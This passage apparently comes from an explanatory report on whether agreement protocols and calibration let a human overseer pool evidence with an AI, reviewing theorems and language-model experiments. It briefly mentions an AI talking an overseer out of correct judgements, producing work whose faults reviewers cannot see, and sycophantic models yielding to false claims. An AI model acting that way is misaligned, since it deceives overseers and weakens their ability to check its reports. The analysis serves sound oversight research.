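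The averages here are over days that actually happened, whereas the same equation in Aaronson's proof averages over imagined states weighted by a shared prior.

The limit on conversation length then follows as in Aaronson's proof. If at least a fraction δ of all days continue past a round, that round lowers the average error over all days by at least δε², where days that have already ended keep their final estimate. Two conversation-calibrated parties therefore agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days, which is 1,000 rounds for ε = δ = 0.1.

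This is the same limit as Aaronson's, but it doesn't require a prior. His factor-of-four reduction also applies, because a calibrated report's average squared error is never above 1/4. That leaves at most about 250 more rounds after the overseer's first reply. Because real records are finite and real calibration is imperfect, Collina and colleagues double the limit to 2/(ε²δ), which holds once the record is long enough.

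In Nayebi's theorem, it was unclear whose prior should be used to measure the probability δ. Here δ is a share of actual cases, which anybody can count. But the theorem doesn't control which cases fall into that share, so if one program in ten ends in deadlock, it may be the important one.

### Agreeing on what to do

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to state a probability, and the overseer eventually has to act. Collina and colleagues therefore give a version in which the parties exchange only recommendations. They assume a known score from 0 to 1 for how good each action is under each outcome. The parties stop when each judges the other's recommendation to be within ε of the best action.

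Suppose running a safe program is worth 1, running an unsafe one is worth 0, and rejecting a program is worth 0.7 whether or not it is safe. Each party will recommend running the program if they think it is more than 70% likely to be safe. If the AI's estimate is 75% and the overseer's is 95%, both say "run" and the conversation ends, even though their estimates are 20 points apart. If the AI says "run" and the overseer, at 50%, says "reject", the overseer expects running the program to be worth 0.2 less than rejecting it.

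The calibration condition now applies to each pair of recommendations. A party's average estimate must equal the average outcome over the days when that pair occurred. With two actions, there are only four pairs to check. The overseer still needs to have an estimate but may keep it private.

Over all the days when the AI said "run" and the overseer replied "reject", the overseer's estimates averaged 50%. If the overseer meets the condition, half of those programs were safe, so rejecting them was better by 0.2 a day. A disagreement of size ε therefore improves the recommendations by ε, whereas a gap of size ε between probabilities improved the squared error by only ε². The average value of the recommendations can't exceed 1, so the parties agree within about 1/(εδ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 100 rounds instead of 1,000.

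The limit also stays the same if the outcome has many parts, such as whether the program crashes, leaks data or runs too slowly. With probabilities, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of parts.

### Converting an AI

Collina and colleagues give a simple procedure that makes any predictive model satisfy conversation calibration, however its partner behaves. The AI's first report on each new case is the original model's prediction. For its later reports, the AI keeps a running tally for each combination of round and range of the overseer's last report. If the overseer has just replied 63%, the AI uses the tally for third-round reports that follow a reply of 60% to 70%, which covers only past cases with such a reply.

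Within a tally, the AI looks for two neighbouring values, say 63% and 64%, where the lower has so far been too low on average and the higher too high. It reports either one and, after learning the outcome, records the day under whichever value was closer to the outcome. This keeps errors from building up for long in one direction, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Over T days, the reports in a tally could be made perfectly calibrated by changing them by a total of at most 2√T + 1. For 10,000 days that limit is 201, or an average of about two percentage points a day.

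This takes very little computation compared with Aaronson's sampling trees. But after its first report, the AI makes no further use of what it saw in the program, because its later reports depend only on the round, the range of the overseer's last report and past outcomes. If the overseer is conversation calibrated, then 63% of the programs they rate at 63% are safe, and once the AI has recorded enough outcomes, it will also report about 63%. They agree because the AI defers to the overseer, so any gain in accuracy came from the overseer's reply to the AI's first report.

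The conversion therefore proves that an AI can easily meet the condition, but it does not show that long conversations draw out what the AI knows. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, acknowledge that the earlier theorems do not establish whether the agreed answer uses all the evidence, and replace the condition with a stronger one that requires each party to use its own evidence in later rounds.

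### What the overseer has to do

The theorem requires the same of the overseer as of the AI. In each round, the overseer's replies must be right on average after each kind of report from the AI. The overseer doesn't need to know the AI's prior, how its evidence divides up the possible states, or what it would have reported in some other state. The theorem therefore avoids most of the premises of Aumann's theorem that looked implausible for a human and an AI.

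An overseer could meet the demand by keeping a record of their first hunch about each program, the AI's report, and whether the program proved safe. For a new program, they would look up how often past programs with the same hunch and the same report had proved safe, and reply with that percentage. In the table, an overseer with a hunch of 60% would look up the row for an AI report of 90% and reply 84%. The same kind of correction helps AI systems talk to each other. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) found in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* that language models' stated probabilities were often no more useful to a partner than bare recommendations until corrected against outcomes.

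A fixed formula for combining the two forecasts can't replace the record of past outcomes. Averaging the AI's 90% with the overseer's 60% gives 75%, which is too low, and averaging 30% with 60% gives 45%, which is too high. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that existing methods of combining human and model predictions don't preserve the human's degree of calibration, even when both sides are calibrated to begin with. A system can instead assign each case to one party or the other, but it then has to identify where each is better. The paper shows that it can't do this if the human relies on information that the system doesn't observe, as the doctor does.

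Bayesians with a correct prior satisfy the condition automatically. Suppose such an overseer, given everything they have seen and heard, assigns a 60% probability that a case is safe. In the long run, 60% of the cases with exactly that evidence will be safe. The AI's last report is part of the evidence, so if we sort the overseer's 60% cases by that report, each resulting group is made up of smaller groups that are each 60% safe, and is therefore 60% safe itself. Collina and colleagues prove this by imagining that the outcome is redrawn from the overseer's posterior just after the overseer reports. The redrawing doesn't change the probability of any record, and it makes the overseer's report the true probability by construction.

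The Bayesian overseer's prior must be correct to ensure calibration, whereas Aumann's parties could agree even if they shared a badly mistaken prior. The overseer must also know how the AI produces its reports to work out what they are evidence of.

If both parties are Bayesians with the same correct prior, and the cases are independent draws from it, then every day is statistically the same. Anything that holds on all but a fraction δ of days therefore holds on any single day with probability 1 − δ. Collina and colleagues use this to recover Aaronson's result for a single conversation as a special case, with a limit of 3/(ε²δ) messages.

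Human overseers will need practice. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people eleven sessions of 200 probability assessments each, with comprehensive feedback after every session. Their calibration improved considerably, almost all of it after the first round of feedback. But the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. An overseer who has become calibrated about web applications may have to start again with medical devices. The people in the study were also learning only ordinary calibration, while an overseer has to learn a separate correction for each kind of report the AI makes. The overseer may have to relearn all of these corrections when the developer replaces the AI with a new version that is right more or less often when it reports 90%.

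### When only the overseer is calibrated

An overseer can work on their own calibration but may have no way of making the AI calibrated. The squared-gap step applies to one party at a time, so part of the guarantee survives. If the overseer is conversation calibrated, their latest reply is on average at least as accurate as the AI's last report, and better by the squared gap where they differ. (Sorting the AI's reports into ranges, and small failures of calibration, each take a little off this.)

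This holds however the AI arrived at its reports, because the equation uses only the record. An overseer who used the running tallies would stay calibrated even if the AI tried to prevent it, though this doesn't settle whether an AI can game calibration in other ways.

When both parties are calibrated, each round has to improve on the one before. An uncalibrated AI can repeat the same bad report forever, so quick agreement is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the AI reports 90% for every program in every round, and the overseer, who knows only that 60% of programs are safe, always replies 60%. The overseer is conversation calibrated and has an average squared error 0.09 lower than the AI's, but the two will never agree.

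The overseer's accuracy may also fall during the conversation. Suppose ε is five points and the overseer has sensibly replied 84% and 36% to the AI's first reports, for an average error of 0.1824. The AI then says 50% about every program. The overseer would still meet the condition by replying 60% every time, since 60% of the programs are safe. That reply has an error of 0.24, which is slightly better than the AI's 0.25 but much worse than the overseer's earlier 0.1824. A sensible person would keep the earlier estimates. To build this into the rule, the overseer could sort cases by their own previous reply as well as by the AI's last report. Their error could then never rise above the error of either one. If replies fall into ten ranges, the overseer would have to track ten times as many combinations.

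For an overseer who has the final say, accuracy probably matters more than agreement. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) drops agreement as the goal. The user sets limits on how often the AI may lead them away from a good judgement and how often it may fail to help where they would have gone wrong. While the two converse in ordinary language, an algorithm adjusts to the outcomes to keep within those limits over time. Conversation calibration protects average accuracy but does not guarantee such limits, since the AI could talk an overseer out of some correct judgements as long as it corrected enough mistaken ones.

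### How long the record must be

Collina and colleagues' guarantee of agreement within 2/(ε²δ) rounds requires a record on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) days. For ε = δ = 0.1 this is a billion days, and the constants in their proof raise it to more than ten trillion. An overseer who judged one program a minute for eight hours a day would take about 5,700 years to judge a billion. The version with recommendations needs a much shorter record, which grows as 1/(ε²δ²), or 10,000, multiplied by the fifth power of the number of actions. With two actions this makes 320,000 cases, not counting an unspecified constant.

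These figures allow for an adversary who chooses the cases. If programs come from a reasonably stable source, far fewer cases are needed, and about 400 are enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points. Ten ranges for the AI's reports and ten for the overseer's replies give a hundred combinations in a round, which would require 40,000 cases if they were spread evenly. At one case a minute, that is about four months of work.

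Past cases won't be spread evenly across the possible pairs of reports. An overseer and a decent AI will mostly report similar probabilities, and combinations such as 95% from the AI and 20% from the overseer will be rare. The record will therefore have the fewest cases of sharp disagreement, which is when the overseer would most want to consult it. Grouping reports into wider ranges helps, but it means treating an AI's 81% and its 99% as the same report.

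Even a long record yields only averages. Suppose the overseer has given each of 10,000 programs a 95% chance of being safe, and 500 turned out to be unsafe. The overseer is perfectly calibrated, even if those 500 include every program that handled payments. The usual remedy is multicalibration, which requires reports to be calibrated within each of a list of groups as well as overall. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth give the example of a disease that affects 80% of female patients and 20% of male ones. A forecast of 50% for everybody is calibrated overall but wrong for both groups. An overseer could put payment programs on the list, but each group needs enough cases of its own, and somebody has to think of it beforehand. An average can therefore still conceal errors on rare cases, as Aaronson's δ could.

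### Which oversight tasks supply outcomes

A shared prior would apply even to questions that nobody will ever answer, but a record of outcomes can't. The theorem assumes that both parties learn the outcome every day, whatever they decided, and oversight tasks vary greatly in how closely they meet this assumption.

| What the overseer has to judge | How the outcome becomes known | When |
|---|---|---|
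| Whether a code change will break the company's other programs | Automatic tests or user complaints | Hours to days |
| Whether a patient will develop sepsis today | Diagnosis | By the next day |
| Whether a program has a serious security flaw | Someone finds one, or nobody does | Perhaps years later |
| Whether a program the overseer rejected was safe | Someone runs it anyway | Usually never |
| Whether a ten-year research plan is sound | The plan succeeds or fails | After several generations of AI |
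| Whether an AI would misuse control of a power grid | It gets control | Too late |

Calibration is most useful when the outcome arrives after the decision but soon enough to inform the next one. If a test can settle the matter before the overseer has to decide, they should run it instead of having the conversation. The tasks in the first two rows of the table are well suited to calibration, and there are many of them. But they are mostly routine, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results give little reason to expect calibration on routine tasks to carry over to other kinds.

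Even in routine work, an overseer who never runs programs they rate below 70% has no outcomes to check their low estimates against. If they say 30% when the true share is 65%, they will keep making that mistake and rejecting programs that are nearly good enough. One remedy is to run a random sample of the rejected programs, perhaps one in twenty, in an isolated test environment. This takes little effort for ordinary software, but it doesn't help with actions that can't be tried safely, which are the ones people most want overseen.

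Security flaws pose a different problem, because the outcome is visible only when it is bad. If nobody finds a flaw in a program within a year, the program is recorded as safe, even though it may still have one. The overseer and the AI can therefore be perfectly calibrated about whether anyone will find a flaw within a year, yet far too optimistic about whether one exists.

Where no outcome is available, an organisation might use the verdict of an expert panel instead. The theorem would still apply, but the overseer and the AI would quickly agree only on what the panel will conclude. If the AI could produce work whose faults the panel couldn't see, the record would look excellent. Using the overseer's own later opinion would be even worse, because the AI would only need to predict what the overseer will think.

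Delayed outcomes are easier to deal with if the cases don't change much. Collina and colleagues' *Collaborative Prediction* also gives a version in which the parties learn from a batch of past cases with known outcomes, then converse about new cases without waiting for their outcomes. A company could pay for a thorough investigation of several thousand old programs and use the results for years. This version assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. If the AI starts writing a different kind of program, or gets much better at writing the same kind, that assumption fails, and the overseer may not notice until outcomes come in again.

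## When agreement is also accurate

Suppose someone flips two fair coins, shows one to the AI and the other to the overseer, and asks both how likely it is that the coins landed on different sides. Whichever side each of them sees, the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so both say 50%. They agree at once, and they would learn nothing by repeating the number. If they had told each other what they saw, both would have known whether the coins matched.

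A record of past outcomes would not expose the problem. Over many pairs of flips, the coins differ half the time, so both parties are perfectly calibrated, and even conversation calibrated. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) calls this kind of agreement a false consensus.

Agreement can also make the parties more accurate while leaving evidence unused. Suppose a new program and a customer's existing system each use one of twenty network ports, which are numbered channels for communicating with other programs. Each is equally likely to use any port, and the new program will crash if both use the same one. The AI knows the new program's port, and the overseer knows the existing system's. The AI has also run a conclusive test for bugs. 20% of programs have bugs, and bugs always make a program unsafe.

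Before hearing from the AI, the overseer puts the chance that the program is safe at 76% (80% × 95%). If the test finds no bug, the AI reports 95%, and the overseer moves to 95% too. The overseer has learned something important, but one in twenty of these programs will still crash, and the AI could have prevented every crash by naming the port.

The table compares the two cases with the nine-state conversation about software. The last column gives the error the overseer would have had with both parties' evidence. Only the nine-state conversation reaches the estimate that the pooled evidence supports, which is called information aggregation.

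| Case | Overseer's average squared error at the start | After agreement | With pooled evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bug test and ports | 0.182 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Nine states | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.074 |

### Evidence with diminishing returns

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) prove in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* that agreement brings the parties close to the pooled estimate if their pieces of evidence are substitutes. Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, like readings from two thermometers in the same room. They are complements if each is worth more to someone who has the other. The AI's and overseer's coins are complements, because the AI's coin is worthless on its own but settles the question for anyone who has seen the overseer's.

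The value of evidence here is the amount by which it lowers the expected squared error. The condition is:

value of the AI's evidence to someone who has the overseer's ≤ its value to someone who does not

For the coins, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0. The inequality must hold before anyone speaks, and also when we restrict what the AI may have seen to any subset of the possibilities and what the overseer may have seen to any other. Otherwise, evidence that looks like substitutes at first could become complements during the conversation.

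To see why the condition works, imagine sorting the AI's possible estimates into narrow bands. If the parties nearly agree, the overseer can almost always tell the AI's band from their own estimate, so hearing the band would hardly change their mind. The AI also has more detailed evidence, but it could move the estimate of an onlooker who knows only the band by no more than the band's width. Under the condition, that evidence improves the overseer's estimate no more than the onlooker's. So on average, the AI's evidence would not move the overseer's estimate far.

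If the average squared gap between the parties is at most 4ε, each party's average squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3). This bound is weak. To guarantee that the overseer is typically within ten percentage points of the pooled estimate, the parties would have to be typically within about 0.006 percentage points of each other. The overseer may be much closer to the pooled estimate than the bound guarantees, but can't use the theorem to derive a useful margin of error from a two-point gap.

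Aaronson warned that two parties may nearly agree for a long time and then disagree sharply. The theorem implies that with substitutes this can't happen on average, because parties who are already close to the pooled estimate have little left to learn from each other.

Frongillo and colleagues also extend their results to other ways of measuring a gap. If one party gives a catastrophe a one in ten billion chance and the other gives it one in a hundred, the squared gap between them is tiny, but few people would say they agree. The gap is large under another measure, KL divergence. Agreement under that measure also implies accuracy if the evidence consists of substitutes under the same measure.

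### Evidence with unrelated errors

Kong and Schoenebeck use "substitutes" differently, to mean that the parties' evidence is independent given the outcome. Suppose the AI and the overseer each run their own test, and the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If we already know that the software is safe, learning that one test passed doesn't help us predict the other's result. The coins don't meet this condition. They are independent at first, but if we know that they differ and see heads on one, we know the other is tails.

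When the condition holds, a single exchange of exact probabilities is enough to pool everything. Each party can multiply the odds:

pooled odds = AI's odds × overseer's odds / prior odds

If the prior probability that the software is safe is 50%, and the AI's evidence alone would raise it to 90% (9:1) while the overseer's alone would raise it to 80% (4:1), then the pooled odds are 36:1, or 97.3%. The parties agree on a number higher than either opening estimate because each has independent evidence that the software is safe.

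The result also covers parties who reveal their evidence less directly, such as by saying only "high" or "low". Kong and Schoenebeck measure information in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with even odds. If each party's remaining evidence would add at most ε bits to what the conversation has revealed, then both parties' remaining evidence together would add at most 2ε. This limit does not apply to the coins, where each party's evidence adds nothing alone but the two together add a full bit.

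Evidence can meet one of these conditions but not the other. If the AI and the overseer have both read the same unreliable test log, their evidence has diminishing returns, because a second copy of the log adds no information. But their evidence is not independent given the outcome, so multiplying their odds would count the log twice.

### A condition on rules instead of evidence

An overseer can rarely check either condition, because both depend on the joint distribution of all possible evidence. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and colleagues replace them with a condition on the rules for turning evidence into predictions. There are three sets of rules: the AI's rules use only its evidence, the overseer's use only theirs, and the joint rules use both. Each set includes the constant rules, which predict the same number whatever the evidence.

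The condition, called weak learning, must hold for every possible joint distribution of evidence and outcomes, and for every γ between 0 and 1:

if error of the best constant − error of the best joint rule ≥ γ,

then error of the best constant − error of the best rule that uses one party's evidence ≥ w(γ)

"Error" means expected squared error. The function w lies between 0 and 1, is strictly increasing, continuous and convex, and never exceeds γ. In words, if the parties together could beat a constant guess, at least one of them must be able to beat it alone, even if only slightly.

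Mathematicians can check this once for a whole type of rule, without knowing anything about the software or the customer. Collina and colleagues prove it for joint rules that are sums of one AI rule and one overseer rule. Apart from an added constant, each party's rules must stay between −C and C, for some C of at least 1/2, and scaling a rule down must give another permitted rule. Then w(γ) = γ²/(16C²). For example, the AI could score technical features and the overseer contextual ones, with the two scores added to give the total. Each party's own scoring can be complicated.

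The protocol guarantees that its final predictions will be about as accurate, on average, as the best of these sums that anyone could have picked in hindsight with access to all the evidence.

This requires more of the parties than conversation calibration does. Each party sorts past cases by the two latest reports, and within every group it must predict at least as well as any of its own rules would have. Suppose both parties then settle on 60% for some group of cases, and some joint rule could predict better there than a forecast of 60%. By the weak learning condition, a rule that uses only one party's evidence could do better too. But that party's forecast is already at least as good as any of its own rules, so no joint rule can do better either.

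The parties also can't stop as soon as they agree. Conversations about different cases would then end in different rounds, and the final answers, taken together, might lose the property the proof needs. The protocol therefore runs for a fixed number of rounds, and Collina and colleagues show that continuing after the parties agree does not make the predictions much worse.

Bayesians who share a correct prior satisfy the requirements automatically. Whatever that prior is, their final estimate is nearly as accurate as the best sum of bounded linear rules, which multiply each piece of evidence by a fixed weight and add the results. After K messages the excess error is at most of order K^(−1/6), so halving this limit takes 64 times as many messages. This improves on Aumann's theorem, but it guarantees only that the parties will do about as well as the best such sum.

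### Why one report may not be enough

Weak learning holds in some cases where the pieces of evidence are complements. Suppose the overseer wants to know how much a program slows down the company's servers. The overseer measured the total slowdown in a trial, but a background job was also running. The AI knows how much the background job contributed. The program's and the job's contributions are independent and equally variable, and all figures are in seconds above the average.

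The AI's evidence alone gives no information about the program, so the AI reports 0. The overseer measured a total of 8 but cannot tell how much of it came from the program, so the overseer's best estimate is half, and the overseer reports 4. The AI infers that the total was 8, subtracts the 3 it knows came from the background job, and reports the exact answer, 5. The parties did not falsely agree at the start because the overseer's evidence was informative on its own, which made their first reports differ.

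If the overseer had decided after hearing only the AI's opening report, the AI's knowledge would have been wasted. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025) use an equivalent example to show that a chain of predictors can be inaccurate even when its members together hold all the evidence. In their model, each predictor sees some of the evidence and the previous prediction, fits the best linear rule to past data, and passes on only its own prediction. If every M consecutive predictors together see all the evidence, the error of a chain of length D comes within order M/√D of the error of the best linear rule on all the evidence. A human and an AI who take turns form a chain with M = 2.

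Kearns and colleagues also prove that having many predictors can't make up for short chains. In the worst case, if each predictor sees one piece of evidence and no chain is longer than D, every predictor's error is at least 1/(D + 1), even if a linear rule using all the evidence would have zero error. So an overseer who collects one report from each of a hundred AI reviewers working separately may miss something that a longer exchange would have revealed. On two real datasets, error fell quickly as chains grew longer, so the worst case may be unusual.

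Accuracy also depends on how the network is arranged. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026) shows that a network fixed in advance can match the best linear rule exactly for any distribution, with each predictor taking input from only two others. For d pieces of evidence, this requires chains with length of order d log d. The number of predictors grows as d², but with a very large constant factor.

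### Technical evidence and context

The port example is a fair test of these conditions because the AI's technical evidence and the overseer's contextual evidence matter only in combination. Without the bug test, both parties immediately report 95%, whatever ports they have seen.

The AI's knowledge of its port does not reduce the expected squared error on its own. For someone who also knows the customer's port, it removes the entire error of 0.0475. The evidence therefore fails the condition of Frongillo and colleagues. A version of their theorem covers evidence that narrowly fails, and adds the size of the failure to the limit on error. Here it correctly gives a limit of 0.0475 on the average squared distance from the pooled estimate. That limit is small, but it equals the error the parties would have if they foresaw none of the crashes.

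The ports also fail Kong and Schoenebeck's condition, because if we know that the program crashed, either port tells us the other.

Whether weak learning holds depends on which joint rules we compete with. It fails if they include "safe unless the ports match", since that rule is perfect and neither party alone can improve on a constant prediction of 95%. If the joint rules are only sums, weak learning holds but doesn't help, because adding separate scores for the program's port and the customer's port can't detect a match. The best sum is therefore also a constant 95%, and the parties meet the guarantee in full without learning anything. Longer conversations don't help, and neither do the networks of Kearns and colleagues, because they too compete only with sums.

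Perfect Bayesians could avoid this problem if a slightly different share of customers used each port. The AI's exact estimate would then differ by port, perhaps 95.12% for one and 94.87% for another. An overseer who knew all the shares could work out the program's port from the decimals and see whether it clashed. Their agreement would be accurate even though the evidence still consisted of complements, so the conditions are sufficient for accuracy but not necessary. Shi and colleagues built a similar artificial task, in which exchanging exact probabilities pools all the evidence but exchanging recommendations does not. A human overseer who hears "about 95%" can't work out the port this way.

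### What quick agreement tells the overseer

The speed of agreement is a poor guide to its quality. Parties with independent tests agree after one exchange, having used everything they know, while parties with port numbers agree even sooner without using any of their knowledge. If both parties are honest Bayesians with a correct shared prior, the overseer can infer that the agreed estimate is, on average, at least as accurate as either party's opening estimate. Quick agreement alone doesn't show that the estimate is close to what their pooled evidence would support.

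The overseer can learn more from how the estimates moved. Suppose the prior was 50%, and both parties independently arrived at 95%. If their tests have unrelated errors, the pooled odds are 19 × 19 = 361:1, and both should move to 99.7%. If they stay at 95%, they may have relied on the same evidence, or one of them may not be updating. If 95% of such programs are safe, their estimates may reflect only that base rate. But movement doesn't prove that they have pooled all their evidence. In the version with the bug test, the overseer moved from 76% to 95% while the port clash remained hidden.

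It therefore helps to ask the AI which facts about the customer would most change its estimate. An honest AI would answer "the port their system uses", and the overseer could supply that in a few seconds. An organisation can also check past agreements by taking the programs that both parties rated at 95% and having someone with both sides' evidence try to predict which ones crashed. If that person succeeds, the parties did not share all their useful evidence when they talked.

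These checks matter most when the overseer was brought in because they know things about the customer that the AI doesn't. The two parties' evidence is then less likely to overlap and more likely to matter only when combined, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they have found every problem.

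## Experiments on exchanging beliefs with language models

Language models can output probabilities when asked, so researchers can test whether two models pool their evidence by exchanging these numbers. Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They first worked out how much evidence each kind of message conveys in an artificial task, then gave each model in a pair half of a maze.

### Coin flips that matter in combination

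The artificial task, chained parity, works with any number of coin flips, but three are enough to show the idea. Suppose the AI sees the first and third flips and the overseer sees the second. Heads counts as +1 and tails as −1. The probability that the software is safe is:

0.5 + 0.20 × b₁ + 0.15 × b₁b₂ + 0.10 × b₁b₂b₃

The overseer's flip, b₂, is uninformative on its own because it appears only in products with the AI's flips. If the flips are heads, tails and heads, the pooled evidence gives 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10, or 45%.

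The AI speaks first. It doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms are as likely to be positive as negative, and it reports 70%. The overseer infers from this that the first flip was heads, and reports 55%. The AI infers from the 15-point drop that the overseer saw tails. It can now work out the last term and report 45%.

Now suppose they exchange only recommendations, and each recommends running the software if it is more than 50% likely to be safe.

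| Speaker | Report when they exchange probabilities | Report when they exchange recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 70% | Run |
| Overseer | 55% | Run |
| AI | 45% | Run |

The overseer would have said "run" after either result, since heads would have given 85%. The AI therefore learns nothing from the reply and stays at 70%, however long they continue. Shi and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the first weight is larger than the second, so every recommendation repeats the first flip.

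With these weights, the recommendation goes against the full evidence in a quarter of cases. The evidence in those cases is almost evenly balanced, so these errors reduce accuracy only slightly. Someone who follows the recommendation predicts the outcome correctly 70% of the time, compared with 72.5% for someone who has seen all three flips.

Reporting probabilities works here only if they are precise. The listener has to be able to recover all the flips so far from each number, which is possible if, for example, the weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. By the seventh message, the two numbers a speaker might report are less than one percentage point apart, so a person who rounds to whole percentages would begin to lose evidence.

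### Reports that lean towards the partner

A model's stated probability may also be biased. Shi and colleagues consider a speaker who misstates its confidence and also leans towards its partner's last report, which is a form of sycophancy:

stated probability = 0.5 + c × (true estimate − 0.5) + λ × (partner's last report − 0.5)

An honest speaker has c = 1 and λ = 0. Suppose instead that the overseer has c = 0.9 and λ = 0.84, and that the AI has just said 70%. The overseer then says 71% if their true estimate is 55%, and 98% if it is 85%. The AI expects to hear either 55% or 85%, so when it hears 71%, it takes the nearer value, 85%, and draws the wrong conclusion about the overseer's flip.

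A record of past cases would solve this problem, because it would show that a reply of 71% to a report of 70% really means 55%. Shi and colleagues prove that, for any c above zero, a corrector that learns from outcomes can recover the true estimate from the stated probability and the partner's last report. The corrected reports are conversation calibrated, which means they match outcomes even after we sort cases by the partner's last report. But if c is zero, the speaker only repeats its partner's report, so the corrector can't recover the speaker's estimate.

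### Two agents in a maze

The maze task comes from *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). Each maze is a 6 × 6 grid with walls in about 30% of the cells. Two agents each receive a map with half the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze.

Shi and colleagues used only mazes with a single correct path, from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agents choose one move at a time, after four rounds of messages, and any wrong move ends the attempt. The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano on 30 mazes, with ten runs per maze. They also trained small neural networks, called correctors, on 100 mazes. A corrector takes an agent's stated probabilities for the four directions and its partner's previous message, and produces adjusted probabilities to send instead.

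| What the agents send | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | Similar to or worse than sending only a recommended move for three models, slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini |
| Corrected probabilities | By round four, at least twice the average success rate of uncorrected ones for all four models |
| How often each move came up in ten sampled answers | About as good as corrected probabilities for GPT-4.1-mini, no better than stated ones for GPT-5.4-nano |
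| The full response | Almost no success for either of the two models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano |

So asking a model for a probability is not enough to get the benefit the theory predicts. The correction also reduced the agents' conversation calibration error, as predicted.

The doubled success rate probably reflects a smaller improvement in the individual moves. A path across the grid takes at least ten moves, all of which must be right. If errors are independent, increasing the accuracy of each move from 87% to 93% is enough to raise the success rate from 25% to 48%.

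Some of the improvement also had little to do with exchanging evidence. Because of where the mazes start and end, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore tried a crude rule that replaced a model's probabilities with 50% for down and 50% for right whenever it favoured up or left. This rule can never solve a maze whose path goes up or left, yet for GPT-5.4-nano it worked about as well as the trained corrector. Most of that model's gain seems to have come from no longer choosing up or left too often. For GPT-5, the corrector did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, which is some evidence that it also learned something subtler.

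An overseer who uses a corrector for an AI's reports should likewise check that the corrector beats a simple rule based on the overall share of safe programs.

### Free conversation

The failure of full responses is surprising because they contain everything the agent wrote, including its reasoning. GPT-5.4-nano can solve more than 85% of the mazes when it sees the whole map, so it can read a map. Shi and colleagues suggest that long or noisy messages are hard to use. Their set-up may have added to the difficulty, since each agent saw only its partner's latest response and the prompt ended with an instruction to hurry.

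An earlier experiment by Davidson and colleagues was more favorable to free conversation. Their agents could discuss the maze for up to 50 turns and received partial credit for getting closer to the goal. Almost all of the 32 models they tested still did worse with a copy of themselves than when they worked alone with both half-maps. In one conversation, two copies of Grok-3 misunderstood each other because one gave coordinates as row and column while the other took them as column and row, an error that calibration would not have fixed.

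Results also depended on who spoke first. When OpenAI's o3 was paired with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, they scored 0.77 out of 1 if o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 if GPT-4.1-mini did. o3 typically opened by setting out a coordinate system, describing its map and asking for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1-mini opened less carefully, o3 partly copied its style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved a weaker pair's results, but bringing o3 in later helped less. People usually start conversations with AI systems, so an overseer who opens with a vague question may get less out of a capable AI than they could.

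### How readily models give way

The sycophantic speaker in the formula is theoretical, but real models do give way to a partner. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found that when a user insisted a model's answer was wrong, simply repeating the claim led models to adopt it 15% of the time. Emotional appeals and fallacious arguments worked slightly less well. The kind of task explained far more of the variation than the model family did, so a corrector fitted to one kind of task may be wrong for another, even with the same AI.

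*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) summarises a 2026 finding by Qu and colleagues that apparent agreement among peers misleads models that were right more easily than it corrects models that were wrong. It also describes another experiment, in which misleading cues from peers caused a panel of models voting on safety to raise a false alarm about every harmless item. An overseer who has several AI systems discuss a program before they report may therefore get a unanimous verdict that is worse than their separate verdicts.

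*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) attributes most of the conformity in such tests to effects that appear without any speaker. The cause matters for explaining the behaviour, but a corrector needs only a stable pattern. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally, so a model may change what it says without losing its earlier view.

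*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) simulated trials in which a prosecutor or a defender tries to persuade a judge. It found that models came close to Bayesian updating by default, but deviated from it in predictable ways, even when the researchers told them to follow Bayes' rule. Because these deviations are predictable, a record of outcomes can correct them.

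### Why these are not tests of an overseer

Experiments in which two models share a goal don't test whether a human can oversee an AI. Both agents in a maze have the goal of reaching the exit, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. The researchers also know the correct move at every step and can train a corrector on as many mazes as they like. A human overseer sees fewer outcomes, waits longer for them, and cannot assume that the AI shares their goals.

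Replacing one model with a simulated human would not help much either. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models with 391 people who gave their views on three topics before and after reading messages from their peers. On average, the people moved only slightly towards more balanced positions, and the models reproduced these changes poorly. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found a similar problem in groups. A protocol that brings simulated people to agreement might therefore fail with real people.

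### People who revise their estimates

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who gave probabilities before and after consulting a model. In the first study, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban. They could talk with the model, GPT-3.5, for as long as they liked, and they knew that it was right most of the time but not always. When asked directly beforehand, GPT-3.5 had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly.

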